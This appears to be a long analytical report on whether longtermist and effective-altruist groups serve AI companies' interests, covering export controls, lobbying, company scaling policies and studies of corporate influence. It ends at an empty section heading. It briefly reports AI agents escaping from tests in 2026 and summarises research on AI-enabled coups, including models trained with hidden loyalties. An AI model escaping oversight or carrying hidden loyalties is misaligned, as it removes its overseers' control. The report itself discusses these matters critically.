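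Nvidia has prospered without the Chinese market. In the quarter to July 2026 it took in $96.2 billion, more than double what it made a year earlier, and it forecast $108 billion for the next quarter while assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China. While its chips are scarce, those it cannot sell in China go to American buyers instead. Nvidia loses any difference in price, plus whatever it would have earned from Chinese customers once the shortage ends. American developers gain because they no longer compete with Chinese firms for those chips, which is probably worth more to them at present than any delay to Chinese models.

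Huang has consistently argued that the controls push China to build its own chips and shut American companies out of a large market (Fortune, 2025). *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) names Huawei and Cambricon as the likely winners. Huang's argument serves Nvidia's interests but isn't obviously wrong. Nvidia also called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, resisted stronger controls. Sacks took the same side inside the White House, arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips.

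In 2024 Nvidia had also joined IBM, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz in a loose campaign to lobby Congress, which argued that strict safety rules would give America's lead in AI to China. At the same time, Nvidia was asking for permission to supply chips for Chinese AI.

Nvidia's position shifted only in November 2026. Huang resigned after acknowledging an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that Nvidia supplies, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. In between, Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China although it had American approval. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was changing its market (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). On 30 November, the day before Huang's meetings with Congress began, the company promised to make neo-cloud firms verify the identity and location of their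 users, and said it would support congressional efforts to limit chip transfers (Stepansky, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). These concessions cost Nvidia little, because it already expected no revenue from China, and it made them under pressure from a scandal that did not involve longtermists.

The new rule may hurt cloud companies more. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that customers and providers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI. SemiAnalysis also calculates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is roughly a million H100s, so the earlier controls let a large number of chips through.

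### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

Anthropic has been the most vocal corporate supporter of export controls. Dario Amodei has warned that China could "surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay he described an "entente" in which allied democracies develop AI quickly while denying rivals the chips, then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they liberalise. According to Transformer, he credited the idea to a draft from RAND, a think tank with longtermist funding. Anthropic stands to gain from the strategy.

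This is an argument about power, and a lead does little for safety unless the leading country also slows down or takes more care. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei never shows how a small lead in models becomes military domination. He adds that AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances might not remain under US control.

Anthropic has nevertheless acted against some of its commercial interests to support its position. In 2025 it stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, and said this lost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. In January 2026, two months after Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His willingness to say this publicly suggests that the company was not concerned only with its suppliers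 and investors.

OpenAI talks about China at least as much but wants different policies. Transformer found that its comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, in support of faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. OpenAI has been lukewarm on chip export controls. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that his instinct was that they don't work, when OpenAI was planning a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates that needed American export licences. Altman had also used the race with China as a sales pitch in 2017, when he told intelligence officials that the country had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official concluded that the claim was only a way to ask for money.

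### Safety as a pretext for protection

In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow argues that American AI companies would love to stop fighting one another and be protected from China, and that fear of superintelligence might get them both. US law supports him, since it restricts chip exports but not the use of chips at home. If safety were Washington's main reason for controlling chips, one would expect some limit within the United States, where developers have the most chips and where agents escaped from tests this summer.

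The history fits the regulatory capture explanation less well. Much of the industry opposed the controls, and Nvidia, its most valuable company, opposed them most strongly. Anthropic wanted stricter rules in 2025, but Trump relaxed them. When the administration tightened them in November 2026, its officials were publicly attacking Anthropic and effective altruism, so they are very unlikely to have done it to help the company. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that a developer's lobbying changed the policy, but the developer that lobbied most had the least access to the officials who set it.

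The controls also give American AI companies little protection, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, and customers in other countries can download them. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the controls raise rivals' costs but do little to raise the price American companies can charge. The new rule may change this if it cuts Chinese developers off from rented chips.

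### Proposals that would bind American developers too

Domestic limits on training are a much better test of motives than export controls. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. Countries would verify one another's compliance by tracking chips.

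Under this treaty, every frontier developer, including Anthropic, would have to stop, and Nvidia's customers would lose most of their reasons to buy its chips. Amodei holds that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. So a group central to the longtermist tradition wants something that the company closest to the movement rejects. None of the bills produced a split this clear, although writing a treaty that nobody has adopted takes less courage than defending a bill that might pass. The cluster limit would also catch many start-ups and universities, as Andreessen feared, but it would not protect the big companies from their competition.

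Doctorow argues in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026) that even a halt could rescue the companies, because they lose more money with each generation of models and a halt would end the competition. Suppose that two developers each earn $30 billion a year from existing models, after running costs, and spend $25 billion training the next one. Neither can stop alone without losing its customers, but a law that stopped both would raise each one's profit from $5 billion to $30 billion, so their executives might well welcome it.

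His argument works best for a company near collapse. At 30 times earnings, $30 billion in profit supports a valuation of $900 billion, far below the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic listed. Smaller firms would also catch up once the leaders stopped, and prices would fall. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies more generally that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. That is a good answer for warnings about extinction but a weaker one for warnings about China, since Altman was already citing the Chinese threat to raise money in 2017.

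AI Frontiers, which published Williams's attack on effective altruism, also ran an excerpt from a book by the journalist Garrison Lovely, *The AI Arms Race Is Not Inevitable. It's Just Profitable* (2026). Lovely argues that stopping the race to artificial general intelligence is entirely possible and that business interests stand in the way. According to MINT's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026), he had proposed in *Time* in August that the United States ban training runs larger than those that produced the models that had escaped, seek an agreement with China based on verification, and make companies disclose the models they use internally. He also discussed his book in October on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us*.

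The lobbying record gives him considerable support. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI", and a group funded by Meta tried to discourage state laws with advertisements about the race with China. Yet Meta's trade association opposed stronger limits on selling chips to China. If these companies had mainly feared a Chinese lead, they would have wanted the controls. Industry insiders who spoke to Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, doubted that the race could be reconciled with safety at all, but that belief is convenient for them because their firms profit from the race.

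Profit doesn't explain everyone's position, though. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) points out that many of the main players want both to slow AI down and to beat China, and that some of them are officials with nothing to sell. A ban on larger training runs would also need Beijing's agreement to last. The United States could start counting its own chips now, but verifying a treaty would mean inspecting Chinese data centres, some of which are full of Huawei chips that no American registry covers.

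## Positions shared with AI companies, and issues left alone

Longtermist groups often opposed the largest AI developers on bills and export rules. Critics' stronger evidence is that longtermists helped start, fund or staff three of the leading AI companies, wrote policy proposals with those companies' employees, and have said little about several issues that cost the companies a great deal of money.

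### Founders, funders and staff

When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010, few investors took artificial general intelligence seriously. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Peter Thiel, who invested, as did Tallinn. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky, who wants the research to stop, had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get its funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

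Fear of AI also led to the founding of OpenAI in 2015. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), its founders thought a non-profit was the most trustworthy structure for building AGI, in contrast to Google's commercial lab. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI didn't "ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders", and opponents of its later restructuring quoted him in *An Open Letter*.

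In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years and said it expected the partnership to matter more than the money. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. OpenAI says Musk gave the non-profit less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million, so this grant supplied about a fifth of the total (30 ÷ 135 ≈ 22%).

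Two of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 had ties to effective altruism. One was Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. The four said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and both directors lost their seats. People linked to longtermism had used formal power over a frontier developer against its chief executive, which hardly served the company, but that power had little effect once employees and investors objected.

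Their research was worth much more to the industry. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and others published a way of training AI systems on human preferences. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. The researchers worked on safety and wanted machines to do what people intend. Their method later helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT and made the product far easier to sell, though companies would probably have found something similar before long.

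Longtermist funders and AI companies also pay for some of the same research. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) counts $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research focused on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. OpenAI offers grants for the same subject, and a British project combines money from governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropy. AlgorithmWatch sees this funding as a sign of distorted priorities. People who fear losing control of AI have good reason to study alignment, but companies also have a commercial reason to welcome philanthropic funding for it, because customers want models that follow instructions.

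Among AI companies, Anthropic has the closest ties to longtermists. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), which draws on interviews with former employees, reports that the founders acted mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough or deserve to control such a technology. Some interviewees said that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part. Most early staff came from the AI safety community, and in 2025 the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board.

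People also keep moving from longtermist organisations to AI companies. MacAskill notes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that some employers pay new safety researchers about $1 million a year, including shares. One researcher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 wrote that no private company should be able to impose the risks of advanced AI on every living person. He still accepted shares in Anthropic, partly so that he could give money away.

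This is good evidence that longtermists helped the industry grow. It is weaker evidence that their policy positions serve it, since starting a rival to OpenAI did not help OpenAI. But the longtermists who joined companies also gave those companies a reputation for caution, which was useful when legislators began asking whom to trust.

### The joint proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to grant and withdraw licences for AI projects above a certain level of capability. He also asked for safety standards, tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, and independent audits. He said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source developers. IBM's witness at the same hearing opposed a new agency and wanted rules on particular uses of AI.

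A few days later Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, argued in an essay that governments should not apply similar standards to "technology far below this bar", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Andreessen's suspicion of a cartel looks most plausible here, since the leading company was asking for licences, but by exempting small developers OpenAI gave up much of the protection that a cartel would want. That month Altman also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act.

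On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it. The statement named no law, agency or limit, so signing it committed a company to nothing. It gave longtermists' warnings a respectability they had lacked and let executives present themselves as responsible. A year later, however, legislative staff in California used the executives' signatures to justify binding rules.

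In July, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and 23 co-authors, some of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and ways of making developers comply, which might include licences to train or release the most capable models. They thought self-regulation would not be enough, and they acknowledged the danger of regulatory capture.

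The entry-barrier version and the independence hypothesis both predict support for licences, so the paper is consistent with either. There was good reason to include the company employees, who knew the technology better than almost anyone in government. But with them as signatories, readers could not tell whether a proposal was missing because it was unwise or because the employees would not have signed a paper containing it.

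On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, protect unreleased model weights and tell users when content was AI-generated. There was no penalty for breaking these promises. Nine weeks after Altman's testimony, the companies had moved from asking for licensing to making promises they could interpret for themselves. This supports the accusation that talk of catastrophe produced weak rules, but Congress had no majority ready to enact licensing, so the alternative may have been no rules.

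The later history of licensing is better evidence of motives. OpenAI and longtermists both supported licensing in 2023, but their agreement lasted only about a year. OpenAI then lobbied against SB 1047, a bill that a longtermist group sponsored and that did not even include licences. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". If OpenAI had wanted licences as a barrier to entry in 2023, it had presumably decided by then that they were not worth having.

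### Safety policies that companies wrote

The most lasting product of this cooperation was the company safety policy. METR, then part of Christiano's research centre, promoted the idea of "responsible scaling" in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Under such a policy, a company names a dangerous capability, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the company promises to put certain safeguards in place before continuing to train or release it. OpenAI published its own version in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

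Companies can write these policies in months, while a law takes years, and can revise them as tests improve. Legislators in California and New York later made the practice a legal requirement. But the company still chooses which capability to test, designs the test, judges the result and may rewrite the policy. Karnofsky, who had argued for this kind of "if-then" commitment in 2024 while at the Carnegie Endowment, led the revision of Anthropic's policy published in early 2026.

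*Time* reported that the revision dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. The company would reportedly delay only if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop alone. Karnofsky, speaking for himself in an interview, had said that in doubtful cases the main question is what a pause would accomplish.

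Suppose four equal developers together create a 10% chance of catastrophe. If one stops, its customers and staff go to the others, and the chance falls only to 9%. If stopping also has a 20% chance of persuading governments to halt the rest, the expected risk falls to 7.2% (0.8 × 9%). Most of the benefit comes from the persuasion, and the people estimating that chance own shares in the company that would have to stop. They may be right that the chance is small, but a promise made in advance was supposed to take that judgement away from them.

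The change supports the weak-rule version more clearly than anything in the bills does. A founder of the tradition's largest grantmaker helped write voluntary rules, then helped loosen them once they became inconvenient. This doesn't mean longtermists in general approved, and many were furious by the autumn.

### What longtermist groups rarely discuss

No longtermist group has made copyright, privacy or wages its main campaign on AI, though these issues matter financially. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. That is 1,500 times the maximum fine for a single violation of California's SB 53. The longtermist groups that sponsored SB 53 said little about the lawsuit.

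On labour, longtermists have usually asked for information. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that "many safety advocates", including his company, have concentrated on transparency laws, export controls and collecting data on what AI does to jobs, and concedes that these are not enough. Some economists close to the movement go further. Anton Korinek, a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, has written about taxing and redistributing the gains from AI, but such research has not led to lobbying on the scale seen over the frontier bills.

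The best-known longtermist proposal on profits is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute published in 2020. A company would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit, and the promise would bind it by contract. Their example works like income tax brackets:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket given away |
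|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

With world output at about $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of profit. A company with a profit of $200 billion would give away 1% of the remaining $80 billion, or $0.8 billion (0.4% of its profit). With a profit of $2 trillion, it would give $171 billion, or 8.5%. The American federal tax rate on corporate profits is 21%. O'Keefe and colleagues meant the clause for a future in which one company earned a large share of the world's income, and it would be unfair to read it as a substitute for tax. Still, it is voluntary, and it would take almost nothing from any company that exists today. OpenAI dropped its own cap on investors' returns, the nearest thing in practice, in its 2025 restructuring.

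Longtermists' silence about copyright is weak evidence about their motives, because someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction will not spend much time on book royalties. Antitrust is a better test because it bears on what longtermists say they fear, a small group gaining permanent control. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission examined Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. The main longtermist groups ran no public campaign on the inquiry comparable to their work on SB 1047.

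Much of what longtermists did write about antitrust was about cooperation between companies. Competitors who agree to delay a product risk breaking competition law, even if they do it for safety. Researchers at Cambridge and at GovAI have studied which agreements would be lawful and whether governments should permit more of them. The Cambridge researchers, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, also argued in 2022 that competition authorities should look at concentration in the supply of computing. That scrutiny would have been unwelcome to Nvidia and the cloud companies, but the proposal attracted less attention than the work on cooperation.

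Work on AI-enabled coups is the main exception to this reticence. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the Oxford research group Forethought, which MacAskill helped to start, described how a few people might use advanced AI to seize a country. Dictators need soldiers and officials, who may refuse to obey, but AI systems could replace them. The head of an AI company might train models to obey only him, hide a loyalty to himself in systems that the army later buys, or keep the strongest models for his own use. The three researchers recommended that companies prohibit such loyalties, let outsiders check for them, and divide access to powerful systems among many people.

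They named the heads of AI companies among the people who might attempt this, which apologists for the industry would be unlikely to do. OpenAI has since adopted some of the language, writing in *Built for broad benefit* that power should not end up concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals. But nobody has yet turned the recommendations into a bill, and several depend on companies policing their own leaders.

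### The break with Anthropic

In July 2026 employees at OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their own companies down. *Misanthropic Altruism* (Pirate Wires, 2026), which is hostile to effective altruism, counts more than 1,200 signatories, while *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) gives 1,134, which may be an earlier count. Pirate Wires also notes that many signatories were about to become very rich. A slowdown could have reduced the value of their shares, but they were asking for one that would apply to their competitors too.

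Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who had worked for three years on the early stages of model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September over the danger of human extinction from AI. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, says that Coxon's post on X had 159 million views. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, concedes that AI companies make poor messengers about risk, because people can reasonably suspect them of marketing or seeking regulatory capture. It is harder to suspect someone who leaves. Alexander estimates that Coxon gave up millions of dollars in shares, and says Daniel Kokotajlo put $2 million at risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. Alexander also cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, but the fear plainly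 isn't confined to people with a product to sell.

Within days, Amodei called for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that work on preventing risks needs time to catch up, and mentions that his support for regulation had already led people to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #81*, attribute a surge in public attention to the resignation and the executives' calls. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial races make AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

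Hendrycks had by then turned against some of his former allies. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) accuses utilitarians at AI companies of being willing to risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. The accusation challenges the basic longtermist calculation, because if minds running on computers count as much as people, and there could be vastly more of them, a person who simply adds up wellbeing might accept a future without humans. Few longtermists say they would accept this. But the argument gives an AI company a moral reason to keep developing AI that doesn't depend on benefits to anyone now alive, and Hendrycks thinks some employees believe it.

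In October safety advocates quarrelled with Anthropic over a leaked draft of a federal bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. Until then, Anthropic and groups such as Encode had mostly been on the same side in disputes over federal preemption of state law.

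The open break with Anthropic came on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself, after warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It also alleges that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". "Quietly" is unfair, since the revised policy was public and *Time* wrote about it. The lobbying charge is the capture accusation. Torres signed the statement, as did Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Huw Price, who co-founded Cambridge's existential risk centre with Tallinn.

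The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that the centre had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. Some signatories had commercial reasons to sign. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models. The heads of the Authors Guild and of Fairly Trained, which campaigns for creators' rights over training data, also signed, although the statement does not mention copyright.

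Unlike the bills, the statement took a position that Anthropic could not possibly have welcomed. For the Center for AI Safety, the earlier estimate of 3.5 to 1 in favour of independence can be written as a 70% probability that it is independent and 20% that it serves Anthropic, leaving 10% that it serves a rival, which is included because Hendrycks has advised xAI. If an independent group had a 20% chance of leading such a statement, a group serving Anthropic 1%, and a group serving a rival 40%, then the statement raises the probability of independence to 77%, lowers that of serving Anthropic to 1%, and raises that of serving a rival to 22%.

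It does not do the same for the rest of the movement. The roughly 90 signatories named on the statement's website include nobody from Coefficient Giving, GovAI or METR. These organizations may have disliked the wording or preferred to keep working with the company. Coefficient also has the financial ties that the statement's critics would point to.

On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems without people directing the work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision and wanted developers to compete on safety. Its prospectus warned investors of existential risks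 to humanity.

Williams published his attack on effective altruism the same day. The movement's closeness to AI companies, which he criticizes, resembles the cultural capture that Kwak described. He also extends Hendrycks's complaint to the whole movement, which he thinks is too open to handing the future to AI.

Williams is right that closeness to the industry creates a conflict of interest, and an outsider can fairly ask effective altruists to show that it hasn't influenced a proposal. But his conclusion that the movement can't stop the industry seems too strong. The people trying hardest to stop it include Soares, whose institute has taken longtermist money for years, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who used to work at an effective altruist research organisation. Williams's argument fits the large grantmakers better than the movement as a whole, because they expect so much of their future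 money to come from Anthropic's shares.

### Who moved towards whom

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. According to Constantin, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says it had already paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped.

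OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. For each token, look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Average the logarithms of those probabilities, change the sign, and raise *e* to the result:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one. The pretraining loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, about 1.39 in this example. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity figures, although competitors can use them to see where it stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company and quoted a METR employee who thought perplexity a better measure for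 pacing than computing power alone, because much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

Anthropic answered on 4 December with Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's own loss curve and offered to collaborate, but he did not want a limit based on loss alone. He argued that loss misses the reinforcement learning that later teaches a model to solve problems and write code, that companies could game the measure, and that a cap would push them to spend more on reinforcement learning instead. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress such a cap would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading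 companies, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a cap on perplexity (12 ÷ 0.52), with a range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov doubts that this would hold exactly, since companies under a cap would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

Anthropic had proposed other figures to watch. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its own risk assessors'.

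A limit on perplexity would restrict the company closest to it most, and a company strong in reinforcement learning least, so either company might be choosing the measure that suits it. But both voluntarily published information that businesses normally keep secret. Both proposals also leave the companies to judge themselves, at least until a law exists. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for such a law alongside steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

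The idea of a coordinated slowdown came from the longtermist side. Alexander cites a 62-page conversation from October 2013 in which Amodei, then working outside the technology industry, discussed superintelligence with Yudkowsky. In 2017, at OpenAI, Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win. In 2026, Brockman signed a proposal for common limits, a year after he helped finance the super PAC that fights state AI laws.

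The companies have moved towards longtermists' earlier positions on the need for shared limits, though it took agents breaking out of tests to move them. They have not accepted anyone else's power to enforce those limits. Some longtermists have moved towards the companies, taking jobs there and favouring rules that the companies can live with, as Karnofsky's revision shows. Others have taken a harder line. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Some company employees signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Kaplan now writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", while the protesters outside his office wanted it banned even with oversight.

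## Interviews, news coding and experiments on attention

Longtermist groups have said little about copyright, wages or antitrust. Their silence would help AI companies much more if it led legislators, journalists and funders to neglect those subjects too. Myers West complained of this effect in 2023. Several research teams have since gathered evidence on which issues get attention and how companies influence AI policy.

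### Interviews with policy experts

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 online sessions in January and February 2024. Two sessions were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with European think tanks.

Most of the experts feared that industry would get rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Some pointed to the EU AI Act, where companies had tried to widen the exemption for open-source models and raise the computing threshold. Only three sessions included any discussion of companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of the experts in those sessions played the idea down. A think-tank executive said developers had yet to make a commercial success of their products, so they were not trying to build regulatory moats. An economist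 said barriers to entry don't apply to "billion-dollar training runs".

The economist's point still holds, but the executive's reason no longer does, since investors now value Anthropic at well over a trillion dollars. The low count also reflects the absence of the people most likely to share Andreessen's worry. The researchers approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models, and their list of roles includes no start-up founder or venture investor.

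The former congressional staffer described a less visible way for a large company to gain. It may want the law to require what it already does, which costs it nothing and forces competitors "to be operating at that level". SB 53 required the kind of safety plan that Anthropic already published, as the single-company version would predict.

Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 sessions, direct advocacy in 13, and influence through academia in 10. The interviewer had first shown each expert a table of possible channels, so the experts might not have raised agenda-setting unprompted. They said that companies warn about losing a race with China, present safety and innovation as being in conflict, and invite officials to workshops that shape their views on which harms matter. None of the researchers' examples of agenda-setting involves extinction.

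In one example, companies and longtermists probably did set the agenda together. An expert said that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's "responsible scaling" policy and the White House commitments had in effect set the agenda for regulation. Within two years, California had made company safety frameworks a legal requirement. METR, which has close ties to longtermism, had helped to promote those frameworks. This example supports the weak-rule version more than the distraction version, because the agenda was about catastrophes and led to a law that required little of the companies.

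The former staffer also said that industry can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" and need not pay anyone to change their mind. Companies do this through advisory boards, endowed professorships and university partnerships. Anthropic's founders and staff could have the same effect on longtermist groups once they start donating. Some of the movement's critics have company ties too. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group of critics of corporate influence, at a conference on fairness in computing, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had.

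Wei was a technology and security policy fellow at RAND, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work. Open Philanthropy has funded RAND, so an unfriendly reader may suspect that a longtermist-funded institution was bound to find the fear of entry barriers exaggerated. Wei also conducted every interview and found some of the experts through personal contacts. However, two co-authors from Harvard coded the transcripts independently and rarely disagreed. Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, a finding that does not especially help either side.

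### A hundred news articles

The AI Accountability Lab, a group at Trinity College Dublin led by Abeba Birhane, studied company influence through news reports. Its researchers counted 249 cases of corporate capture in 25 articles they had shared in a private forum and 75 Reuters articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three AI summits. The choice of articles strongly affected the results, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the shared articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones.

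Two researchers read each article separately and marked which of 27 patterns they saw. Their choices matched exactly for 21 articles, partly for 44, and not at all for 35. Each pair then discussed its disagreements and dropped any case it could not settle. The total of 249 cases therefore reflects agreement between colleagues after discussion, and another team could easily reach a much higher or lower number.

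The researchers also recorded the arguments people used to justify what companies wanted. They found such arguments in 49 articles and sorted them into 11 narratives. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to national interest and competitiveness came next. The other seven were that rules are inconsistent, that innovation should come before regulation, that regulation limits freedom, that lawmakers misunderstand technology, that society needs AI, that AI can cut government waste, and that companies can regulate themselves.

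Extinction risk is not among the 11. This weakens the distraction version, the claim that companies used fear of extinction to fend off rules on present harms. The articles cover the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where catastrophic risk was the main subject, so evidence of that tactic would be likely to appear in them.

The method could have missed companies changing the subject, though, because the researchers were looking for arguments in favour of what companies wanted, and a company can change the subject without making one. Their search also kept only Reuters articles with one of 17 terms in the title. The terms include Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and Meta but not Anthropic, "safety" or "extinction", so the search would have kept a report on Anthropic's warnings only if its title also contained one of the 17.

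The lab's funders include the MacArthur Foundation and the European AI & Society Fund, and it sympathizes with people who study present harms. Wei worked at an institution with longtermist funding. Both teams still found that companies mostly argued against regulation, and their agreement makes the finding more credible than either study would alone.

### Do extinction headlines make readers care less about present harms?

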